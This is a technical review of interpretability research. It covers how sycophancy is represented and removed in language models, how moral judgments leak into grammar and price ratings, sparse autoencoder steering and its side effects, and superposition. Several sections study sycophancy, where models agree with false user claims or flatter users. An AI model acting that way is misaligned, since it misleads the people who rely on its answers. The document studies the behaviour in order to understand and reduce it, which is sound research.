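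To test whether each mode's top eight directions were sufficient to produce its shift, Jain and colleagues added them to the neutral run at layer 18. This reproduced 98 percent of the shift for approval-seeking, 86 percent for warmth and 40 percent for conflict avoidance. Only the first figure is reliable, because the other two had standard deviations of more than 200 percentage points.

For necessity, they removed up to 32 directions and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and calculated

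necessity = (D₁ − D₀) / (D₂ − D₀)

D₁ is the divergence after removing the mode's directions, D₀ is the divergence after removing the same number of random directions, and D₂ is the divergence after setting the whole layer to zero. The highest value for any mode was just under 7 percent.

Jain and colleagues describe this as a behavioral change of less than 7 percent, but the figure is a share of the disruption caused by wiping out a layer. It covers one token, and they did not count how many sycophantic responses became honest. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a more direct test on the behavior it studied, derailed responses. Removing one direction cut these from 21 to 9 out of 50, while removing a random direction left 19.

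They attribute the low necessity to redundancy, and their retrained probe helps locate it. After they deleted ten directions at layer 18, the probe's accuracy on the three modes was 41, 29 and 31 percent. The average, 34 percent, is about chance, so little linear information about the mode remained in that activation. But they had edited only the last token, so later layers could still read the persona description in the prompt. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas, gives this as a reason why removing a single feature rarely changed the behavior tied to it.

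Necessity also varies with the model and the part removed. Pandey found that in 70-billion-parameter models, the heads shared by sycophancy and lying were sufficient but failed a test of necessity. Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* reports a bottleneck in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Weakening the dominant direction in one layer's weights steadily reduced sycophancy when the model had to choose between fixed answers. Changing weights affects every token, which may be why it works when editing one activation does not.

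### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly examine different behaviors. Vennemeyer and colleagues compare agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. Jain and colleagues compare three motives for giving in, but all three of their personas both agree and flatter, so the direction the personas share could represent agreement, praise or playing an accommodating person. Neither paper compares its directions with the other's.

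Their removal tests also measure different things. Vennemeyer and colleagues test whether fixed directions can still detect a behavior in the activations, while Jain and colleagues test whether the next token changes. Neither test measures how much less often a model is sycophantic after a subspace is removed. The filtered questions couldn't show such a drop because the unsteered models were almost never sycophantic on them. On the harder questions, subtracting the sycophantic direction reduced agreement with false claims by only about a tenth, which is consistent with the low necessity in the other study.

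The choice of models may explain some of the remaining difference. Jain and colleagues, who found a large shared component, used only a Gemma model, while Vennemeyer and colleagues used no Gemma models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared the directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the two directions had a cosine of 0.84, and a probe trained on facts detected opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was −0.11 and the AUROC was 0.61.

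In Llama, Baez and colleagues reduced opinion sycophancy to 7 percent by using separate directions for facts and opinions. With a single combined direction, they could reduce it only to 14 percent before too many responses became unclassifiable.

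## Moral, grammatical and economic value

Removing one concept from a model can improve its judgment of another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found that some language models give a correct sentence a low grammar rating when it describes a cruel act, and rate an object as less valuable when it appears next to a crime. After they altered the models' moral signal, the ratings of grammar and economic value became more accurate.

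Researchers call the confusion of moral, grammatical and economic value "value entanglement". They suspected it because English uses "good" for both a kind act and a well-made sentence. The training that turns a language model into an assistant could add to the problem, since it rewards preferred answers without specifying what makes them better.

### Seventeen actions in 136 sentences

Cho and colleagues wrote 17 statements about actions, from saving a child to attacking a crowd, each in four versions with progressively more grammatical errors. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" ends up as "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". Separate groups of 67 English speakers rated morality and grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. These two versions scored 9.1 and 8.7 for morality, and 8.9 and −7.0 for grammar. Across all 68 sentences, the two sets of ratings had a correlation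 of 0.05, so people judged morality almost independently of grammar.

A second set of 68 sentences pairs the same 17 actions with objects at four price levels. In one example, the kidney donor notices a watch on the nurse's wrist, which may be a $25 Casio or a Patek Philippe costing about $39,500. The standard of comparison for this set was retail price.

The models rated the same sentences. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model, moral ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with grammar ratings and 0.73 with price ratings. It rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.8, while people rated it 8.2. Its price ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with real prices when it rated the objects on their own, but 0.24 when the objects appeared in the sentences.

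The table gives correlations for selected models. "Morality" means human moral ratings in the grammar columns and the model's own moral ratings in the price columns. Prices are on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with morality | Price ratings with real price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
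| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.96 |

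The effect also appears in models whose weights are not public. Morality influences the price ratings of GPT-3.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, although the last two rate grammar well. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rate grammar well, but morality has almost no influence on their price ratings. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because OLMo, with 32 billion parameters, does very badly on price, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 billion, shows almost no effect.

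### Confused concepts or a misread question

A model might distinguish price from morality but still misinterpret which one it is supposed to rate. Cho and colleagues tested this by adding a definition to each prompt, such as that economic value means market price regardless of moral associations. This reduced the number of models with a significant price effect from 19 to 5, and the number with a grammar effect from 11 to 6. In OLMo, the price correlation dropped from 0.89 to 0.01, which suggests that the model had misinterpreted the original question. In Gemma 3 4B, the correlation rose to 0.95. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed the grammar effect in all 11 models and the price effect in 15 of the 19.

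Immoral acts are also unpleasant to read about, so the models may respond to unpleasantness instead of immorality. A test of this used new, morally neutral sentences that ranged from pleasant (a hot bath) to unpleasant (a dead rat behind a cupboard). Pleasantness had an average correlation of 0.18 with grammar ratings, about half the figure for morality. The price results were less clear. In Qwen2.5 7B, price ratings correlated more strongly with pleasantness (0.85) than with morality (0.73).

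Another set of sentences paired good acts with unpleasant circumstances and bad acts with pleasant ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and price ratings was still 0.45, and it hardly changed after adjusting for pleasantness. Some of the effect on price therefore seems to be specifically moral. However, morality and pleasantness were still correlated at 0.67 in those sentences, so the separation was far from complete.

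Rare wording can't explain the grammar effect either. Bad grammar and descriptions of atrocities are both unusual in text, but moral and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5 7B still had a correlation of 0.40 on sentences chosen to be equally predictable to the model at every level of grammar.

### Finding the directions

The experimenters computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of value at every layer, as other researchers have done for sycophancy. They used 48 contrasting pairs per direction, none of which came from the test sentences. For morality, one pair contrasts smuggling water into a besieged city with detonating a nuclear device. The grammar pairs are sentences such as "I go" and "I goes", and the price pairs are objects such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic egg.

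The moral direction was validated by intervening on it while the model rated 464 moral scenarios from earlier studies. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68, so the direction does affect moral judgment. But it can't carry the whole moral signal. If it did, deleting the component along it would leave a correlation near zero, and reversing that component would make the correlation strongly negative.

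At layer 21 of the same model, the test sentences' scores along the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. Morality accounted for more of the variation in the grammar score than the number of errors did. Correlated labels, which caused problems in the biographies, probably do not explain this, because pairs like "I go" and "I goes" have no moral content, and morality and grammar vary independently in the test sentences.

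The price direction is harder to interpret. Moral and price scores rise together in the early layers, but at layer 17 their correlation is −0.80, even though the model's final price ratings rise with morality. Interventions on the price direction also had no consistent effect on price ratings. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the ratings' already low accuracy. It could also mean that the model doesn't rely on that direction when it judges a price.

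### Reversal instead of deletion

The main intervention was not an orthogonal projection. For an activation x and a direction d of length 1, the experimenters computed

x′ = x − α(d · x)d

Single ablation (α = 1) deletes the component along d, and double ablation (α = 2) reverses it. If an activation extends 3 units along the moral direction, single ablation leaves 0 and double ablation leaves −3.

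They relied on double ablation because its effects were more consistent and selective. They state that both versions improved grammar ratings at the same layers, but the improvements they plot for Qwen2.5 7B come from double ablation, so there is no reliable result for deletion alone.

Reversing the moral component brought grammar ratings closer to human ratings in some layers. The correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, two other open models, gave similar results. The intervention had little effect on unrelated judgments, such as the sizes of animals. Cho and colleagues counted a change as significant only if it exceeded the change in the animal ratings, which guards against mistaking general disruption for an effect of the moral component.

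Reversal and deletion can have very different effects. Suppose a grammar rating is the sum of the true grammar and a moral bias, which are independent and equally variable. The rating then has a correlation of 0.71 with true grammar. What an intervention achieves depends on how much of the bias passes through the direction:

| Share of the bias along the direction | Before | After deletion | After reversal |
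|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Two thirds | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

If half the bias passes through the direction, deleting the direction removes that half, while reversing it makes that half cancel the other. If all the bias passes through the direction, deletion removes it entirely, while reversal turns a bias toward good acts into an equal bias toward bad ones. In this simplified picture, reversal beats deletion only when the direction carries less than two thirds of the bias. The better results from double ablation would then suggest that much of the moral influence lies outside the direction and would remain after deletion.

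Reversal also removes no information, because applying it a second time restores the original activation. A newly trained probe could therefore read morality from the altered activations as accurately as before, so leakage, one of the four measures, is total. The experiment is good evidence that the moral direction influences grammar and price ratings, but it doesn't show whether deleting a moral subspace would hide morality or spare the other two concepts.

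The reversal also reflects activations around zero rather than around their average. If activations for good acts lie 12 units along the direction and those for bad acts lie 8, reversal moves them to −12 and −8. Most of that change is a shift common to all inputs, whether or not they concern morality, and later layers may never have received activations shifted this way in training. LEACE avoids this by subtracting the average first.

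### How a removal can improve another concept

Naowarat and colleagues measure interference as the error of a probe trained after the deletion. Deleting a direction can't lower this error, except by reducing overfitting, because a probe trained without the deletion could already give that direction a weight of zero.

A frozen model's later layers have fixed weights. If those weights let moral content affect a grammar rating, reducing or offsetting that content makes the rating more accurate. In such a case, the activations already contained the information about grammar, but the later layers combined it with irrelevant moral content, so poor performance on grammar doesn't mean that the activations encode it poorly.

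For price, more seems to have happened than the removal of a bias. If moral value has a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings and is independent of price, subtracting its whole linear contribution raises a correlation of 0.20 with price only to

0.20 / √(1 − 0.73²) = 0.29

The model reached 0.55. Perhaps its ratings had largely depended on the action instead of the object, and depended more on the object once the moral signal was removed. Picking the best of 28 layers may also have inflated the result. Even at that layer, the score was below the 0.78 the model reached for objects on their own, so Cho and colleagues overstate the result for price when they call the confusion "repaired".

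### Why the influence runs mainly one way

Morality affects ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price have little effect on moral ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with human moral ratings and only 0.05 with human grammar ratings. The separation is imperfect, since ablating the grammar direction brought moral ratings slightly closer to human ones at some layers.

Overlapping directions can't explain the asymmetry by themselves, because the cosine between two directions is the same whichever comes first. But they can if one concept varies more strongly than the other. Suppose the moral and grammar directions have a cosine of 0.2, and an activation contains m units of morality and g units of grammar. Its scores along the two directions are

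moral score = m + 0.2g

grammar score = g + 0.2m

If m varies five times as much as g, the grammar score depends equally on both and correlates at 0.71 with morality, while the moral score correlates at only 0.04 with grammar. A large moral signal is plausible because the test sentences range from heroism to mass murder, but this is a conjecture. This explanation fits grammar better than price, because moral and price scores are negatively correlated in the middle layers.

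Cho and colleagues found correlated moral and grammar scores both in the three open models and in versions trained only to predict text, so the overlap begins before assistant training. That training made no significant difference to the correlations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, but it changed their size in the other two models.

In language models, judgments of logical validity and plausibility influence each other. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false, such as "some dogs are cats". In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models on short arguments of this kind. Qwen2.5-32B recognized every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61 percent of those with a false one.

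The directions for validity and plausibility had average cosines of 0.53 to 0.64 with each other, compared with at most 0.17 in absolute value between validity and two control concepts. Adding either direction changed the models' judgments of the other concept. Directions designed to separate the two made the models' reasoning more accurate, another case in which weakening one concept's influence helps a second.

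Some of that overlap may come from the labels. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's own answers instead of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly called about a third of invalid arguments valid when the conclusion was true, and 2 percent when it was false. Arguments with true conclusions are therefore overrepresented among those it calls valid, which moves the average activation for "valid" toward "plausible". The steering results have the same problem because they use the same directions, but the model's errors are independent evidence that it mixes up the two concepts.

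### Overlap that carries meaning

An overlap between concepts isn't always a mistake, since people who rate words on many scales tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same associations in embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, they built a direction from ten pairs of opposites, then compared these directions with human ratings of 301 words.

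In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, many of the cosines between the directions were between 0.1 and 0.3. Pairs of scales with higher cosines also tended to be more strongly related in the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.76. Whitening the embeddings, which removes correlations between directions, reduced the average match between words' positions and human ratings by about 20 percent, because it removed overlap between concepts that people share with the model.

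These overlaps affect what a model does. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's embedding along one direction and measured how the model's judgments of the word changed on the other scales. For example, moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". The side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions, reaching about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. The relationship also held in larger Gemma models and, more weakly, in Llama and Qwen models. We can therefore use the cosines to predict which other judgments are likely to change when we steer a model along one direction.

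Whether such an overlap is worth removing depends on the task. A model that describes how people think about words needs the association between "soft" and "kind", because people have it too. A model that marks grammar doesn't need to associate it with morality, since people given the same sentences rated the two almost independently. Human ratings, unlike a cosine, can show which case applies, but they depend on the material. The words in the survey name real things whose properties often go together, while Cho and colleagues built sentences in which morality and grammar had no connection.

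## Sentence concepts that look separate but change together

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate several hundred thousand sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and domain were known and unrelated to one another. They then searched two language models for features that respond to these concepts. By standard statistical measures, most features were specific to one concept. But when the researchers steered a model with a single feature, other concepts changed too.

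### Sentences with known labels

A program generates the sentences from a grammar, a set of rules that fills templates from word lists. It chooses the labels first and then picks words that fit them. The eleven labels cover voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or "other"). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy.

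The four concepts normally vary independently across the 382,459 training sentences. To imitate messier data, the experimenters made science and positive sentiment occur together more often, in steps up to a perfect correlation. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlation.

The two models were Pythia-70M, a small research model with 70 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has over 2 billion. The experimenters left the weights of both unchanged.

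### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x in two steps. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives a long list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up fixed directions, each multiplied by its feature value:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

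Training adjusts both steps to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second pushes most feature values to zero. Training uses no concept labels, so any match between a feature and a concept emerges on its own.

Each feature has a fixed direction and a value that varies from input to input. Statistical measures compare these values with the concept labels. Steering changes a value manually, which moves the activation along the feature's direction.

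Mueller and colleagues compared several autoencoder designs. The basic one, ReLU, follows the recipe above. Top-K keeps only the largest feature values, here 128 of them. A shift autoencoder works on the difference between the activations of two sentences. ReLU was not very sparse here. In Pythia, over 40 percent of its features were active at a time, compared with about 2 percent for Top-K.

### Disentanglement and completeness

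*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines the two main scores exactly. Both start from classifiers that predict the concepts from the features. Rᵢⱼ is the importance of feature i for predicting concept j, scaled so that the importances for each concept sum to 1.

Disentanglement is high when a feature matters for only one concept. Divide feature i's importances by their sum to get shares Pᵢⱼ. With K concepts, its score is

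Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

Each feature's score is 1 if the feature helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by each feature's importance.

Completeness is high when a concept depends on only one feature. With L features, the score for concept j is

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

Suppose two of four features are equally important for tense and useless for sentiment, while the other two are equally important for sentiment and useless for tense. Each feature then has a disentanglement of 1, but each concept has a completeness of only 1 + log₄ 0.5 = 0.5.

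Disentanglement depends on the choice of axes, unlike the four measures in the earlier sections, which evaluate a whole subspace. If one coordinate encodes tense and another encodes sentiment, disentanglement is 1. Replacing the two coordinates with their sum and difference lowers it to 0, although a linear probe can still recover both concepts perfectly.

Mueller and colleagues found high disentanglement in every type of autoencoder they tested, meaning that most features responded to only one concept. Simple classifiers could also predict all four concepts from the features. The models' original coordinates did worse. Completeness was low throughout, meaning that each concept was spread over many features.

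To estimate how many features encode each concept, the experimenters trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most designs, accuracy levelled off at about ten features per concept, but with the basic autoencoder it was still rising at 50. The low completeness scores suggest an even wider spread. Completeness is calculated using a logarithm whose base is the total number of features, so a concept shared equally by ten features out of 16,384 would still score 0.76. Ten features probably capture most of the information about each concept, with many more carrying the rest.

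Another statistical measure compares a feature's whole range of values across concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, define a separability score for k concepts as

√[(H(average distribution) − average of H) / log₂ k]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the entropy of the feature's values pooled across all the concepts, and the second is the average entropy within each concept. The score is 0 if the feature's values have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if they never overlap between concepts. A feature that is active in 90 percent of the sentences about one topic and 10 percent of those about another has a pooled entropy of 1 bit and an average entropy of 0.47, so its score is √0.53, or 0.73.

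On a collection of news articles, the average score was 0.37 for Gemma-2-2B's own coordinates, 0.65 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. Part of this gain may be automatic, because any feature active for only one concept gets a score of 1, and a feature active on just a few inputs can meet that condition by chance.

Higher separability did not always make it easier to suppress one concept selectively. When Fereidouni and colleagues weakened feature values according to how likely they were to come from the target concept, autoencoder features gave more precise results than the original coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons, but in only 19 of 40 when they set the relevant features to zero.

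### Steering one feature at a time

Because disentanglement was high and completeness was low, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective but possibly weak. They picked the feature that correlated best with each label and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They also added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error so that it would not count as an effect of steering. They then used linear probes at the model's last layer to measure how each label's log-odds changed.

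Let Sᵢⱼ be the size of the change in label j, ignoring its sign, when the experimenters steer the feature for label i. Then

selectivityᵢ = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

independenceᵢ = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Selectivity divides a feature's effect on its own label by the sum of its effects on labels of other concepts. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the effects that other concepts' features have on that label. Both sums leave out the concept's other labels because labels of the same concept are expected to affect each other. For example, making a sentence more scientific should make it less like fantasy. Neither sum includes the feature's effect on its own label, so both scores can exceed 1. At a selectivity of 1, the feature changes its own label as much as it changes all the labels of other concepts combined.

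The table gives average scores at two levels of correlation between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoder's training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
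| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

On average, the side effects add up to more than the intended effect in every row. Even for the most selective single feature, the intended effect was at least as large as the combined side effects in only two of the twelve combinations of model, autoencoder and correlation.

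Even at these scores, steering changes the target label more than it changes a typical other label. Each label's sum includes seven to nine labels from other concepts, so a feature that changed every label equally would have a selectivity of about 0.13. At 0.29, the target changes a little more than twice as much as a typical other label, and at 0.84 nearly seven times as much. The intended effect is usually the largest, but steering also has many smaller ones.

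Correlated labels in the autoencoder's training data don't seem to be the cause, because raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased selectivity in four of the six comparisons. But the language models learned from ordinary text, where science and positive sentiment may well be related.

A more likely explanation is that a feature can detect a concept without affecting how the model uses it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that match a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output, and find the latter much more effective for steering. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated their test with features chosen by estimated effect on the final probe. Steering became stronger but slightly less selective, so picking the wrong kind of feature doesn't fully account for the side effects.

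Some of the side effects could also come from the probes. Mueller and colleagues confirmed that each probe performed at chance on the other concepts, but they tested this on unsteered sentences. As in the four-point example that introduced LEACE, a classifier may use a coordinate that carries no information about the label. Pushing an activation along that coordinate would change the classifier's score without changing the concept. A systematic test on generated text would show whether the concepts themselves change, but the study gives only a few samples. In one, Gemma continued a story opening with a box of pencils before steering toward science, and with a child's genetic disorder afterward.

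### Effects that add up exactly

Two features might cause side effects if one changes how the model responds to the other. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added the changes in log-odds and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. They did this for science and for positive sentiment at five strengths. The sums accounted for 98% to 100% of the variation in the combined changes (R² between 0.98 and 1.00).

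Effects can add up exactly even if neither feature is selective. Suppose steering changes the log-odds as follows:

| Steered feature | Change in positive sentiment | Change in science |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment feature | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Science feature | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The last row is the sum of the first two, so there is no interaction. But the sentiment feature makes text sound more scientific, and the science feature makes it more positive. If we count only these two labels, the sentiment feature has a selectivity of 2.0/1.5, or 1.33, and positive sentiment has an independence of 2.0/1.0, or 2.

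Conversely, a feature that has no effect on sentiment by itself might double the effect of the sentiment feature. It would pass a test of single features but fail the additivity test.

Additive effects are not enough to show that two features operate in separate subspaces, though Mueller and colleagues take them as evidence of this and call such features "disjoint". If the log-odds depend linearly on the activation, the effects of pushing it in any two directions add up exactly, whatever the angle between them, so even two copies of the same feature would count as disjoint.

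Additivity is close to guaranteed for the shift autoencoders because they work at the model's last layer, where the linear probes are also applied. No later layer can make the effects interact, so the change in a probe's score is the dot product of the push and the probe's weights. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, which steer a middle layer, because several non-linear layers follow. However, small interactions hardly lower R² here, because the strengths ranged from 0.1 to 5 times a feature's maximum and produced a wide spread of effects.

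### Does overlap predict side effects?

If additivity can't reveal shared directions, we can measure the overlap between subspaces directly and test whether it predicts side effects. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) does this for several behaviors in language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It divides each behavior into categories by topic and represents each category by a two-dimensional subspace, estimated from pairs of prompts that encourage or discourage the behavior.

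The angles between two subspaces are called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For two subspaces of k dimensions,

overlap = (cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θₖ) / k

Suppose one plane contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The planes share a line, so the first cosine is 1. The second is 0.6, so the overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. For single directions, the formula reduces to r², the fraction of squared length that one direction loses when we delete the other. For larger subspaces, overlap is the average of that loss over all directions in the subspace.

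Sharma and colleagues deleted one category's subspace and measured the effect on the model's decision in every category. They defined the decision as the log-probability of one fixed response minus that of its alternative. The table shows the average size of the change for five categories of one behavior, over the last 12 layers.

| Model | Mean overlap | Change in own category | Change in other categories | Change after deleting a random subspace |
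|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Random subspaces of this size would have an overlap of about 0.0005, so these subspaces overlap far more than chance would produce. But the amount of overlap is a poor predictor of the size of the side effects. In all three models, other categories changed over 90 percent as much as the target category did, even though Llama's overlap was more than twice Gemma's.

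Overlap was also a weak predictor of the size of the side effects within each model. The correlation was 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral, so overlap explained 18, 3 and 5 percent of the variation. Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap indicates which categories can affect each other but not how strongly. Overlap does not always identify these categories, since some pairs with little overlap had strong effects.

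Their test has a weakness because the subspaces they measured for overlap differed from the ones they deleted. Before measuring overlap, they removed the two directions most closely tied to the decision, since all categories might share them, but they left those directions in the subspaces they deleted. The result also depends on how many directions they removed. In Llama, the correlation was 0.54 with one direction removed and 0.02 with four.

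Larger subspaces were less selective. In one layer of Gemma, a single direction per category changed the target category by 2.1 and the others by 1.2 on average. With two directions, the changes were 4.3 and 3.8. Adding a third left the change in the target almost the same, at 4.2, but increased the average change in the others to 5.1.

### Closeness to the decision

Side effects also depend on how close the deleted subspace is to the directions that determine the model's decision. Suppose category A has the direction (1, 0) and category B has (0.6, 0.8), and later layers compute the decision as 0.8 times the first coordinate minus 0.6 times the second. An input with 5 units of B has the activation (3, 4), so deleting A's direction removes (3, 0) and changes the decision by −2.4. An input with 5 units of A has the activation (5, 0), so deleting B's direction removes (1.8, 2.4) and changes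 the decision by −(0.8 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 2.4) = 0.

The overlap is 0.36 in both cases, but only deleting A has a side effect, because B's direction is perpendicular to the direction that matters for the decision. This asymmetry arises with equal signal strengths, although unequal strengths could explain a similar asymmetry, in which morality affects grammar ratings more than the reverse.

In the smaller Llama and Gemma models, strong side effects occurred mainly when two categories overlapped and the deleted category was also close to the decision. This pattern was much weaker in Mistral. Results for the larger models are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, strong effects were associated with subspaces close to the decision, while in another, subspaces further from it tended to have stronger effects.

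Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found many more asymmetric cases in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviors and scored the responses on 67. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. When two behaviors affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. In one Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

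No symmetric measure, like the cosine, can correctly predict the side effects for such a pair. Cosines accounted for at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures accounted for 23 percent. But in the word embeddings of the previous section, the side effects of moving a word grew steadily with the cosine.

Ong and colleagues did better by treating the two behaviors differently. They used unsteered text to estimate how a push at one layer changes the activation a few layers later, then applied a probe for the other behavior to the result. For the largest predicted side effects, the predicted sign was correct 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign.

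Geometry also predicts side effects better in some models than in others. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models, including the two that Mueller and colleagues used. Duan predicted how many other features would change using only geometric properties, such as how closely other features' directions surround the steered feature's direction. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.09 in Pythia-70M, 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.54 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding statistics such as a feature's direct effect on word predictions raised the correlation for Pythia to 0.61.

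### Correcting for overlap

Even if overlap between two directions predicts side effects poorly, we can compensate for the overlap when steering. If the directions have a cosine of 0.8, adding one unit of the first also moves the activation 0.8 units along the second. To move it one unit along the first and none along the second, we can add 2.78 units of the first and subtract 2.22 units of the second. The combined push is 1.67 times as long as the one-unit push, which is also the factor by which an oblique projection can stretch a vector at this cosine.

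*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to four values, including social justice and concern for future generations, in discussions of climate policy. A language model judged whether the steered or unsteered response emphasized each value more. With the correction, the steered response emphasized the target value more in 56.8 percent of comparisons, up from 55.2 percent without it. For the other values, the share fell from 49.4 to 42.9 percent.

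Pan and colleagues measure success by the difference between these shares, which rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points. But a share of 50 percent means no change, so the other values had not become more prominent before the correction, even though the steering directions overlapped heavily. The correction mostly made those values less prominent than they would have been without steering.

Steering more gently doesn't solve the problem either, because it also weakens the intended effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on eleven kinds of side effect in two Gemma models. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect, and no method that changed activations had a consistently better trade-off than asking for the concept in the prompt.

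## More features than dimensions

An oblique projection can delete one concept and leave a second unchanged as long as their directions aren't parallel. But a language model probably represents far more features than its activations have dimensions, and in that case no linear map can delete a typical feature without changing others.

Researchers call this arrangement superposition. They had speculated about it in several papers before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks with known features.

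### How the extra features fit

A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m for any fixed tolerance. A network can therefore give each of more than m features its own direction and represent an input as the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. This causes interference, because a dot product that reads one feature also includes a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

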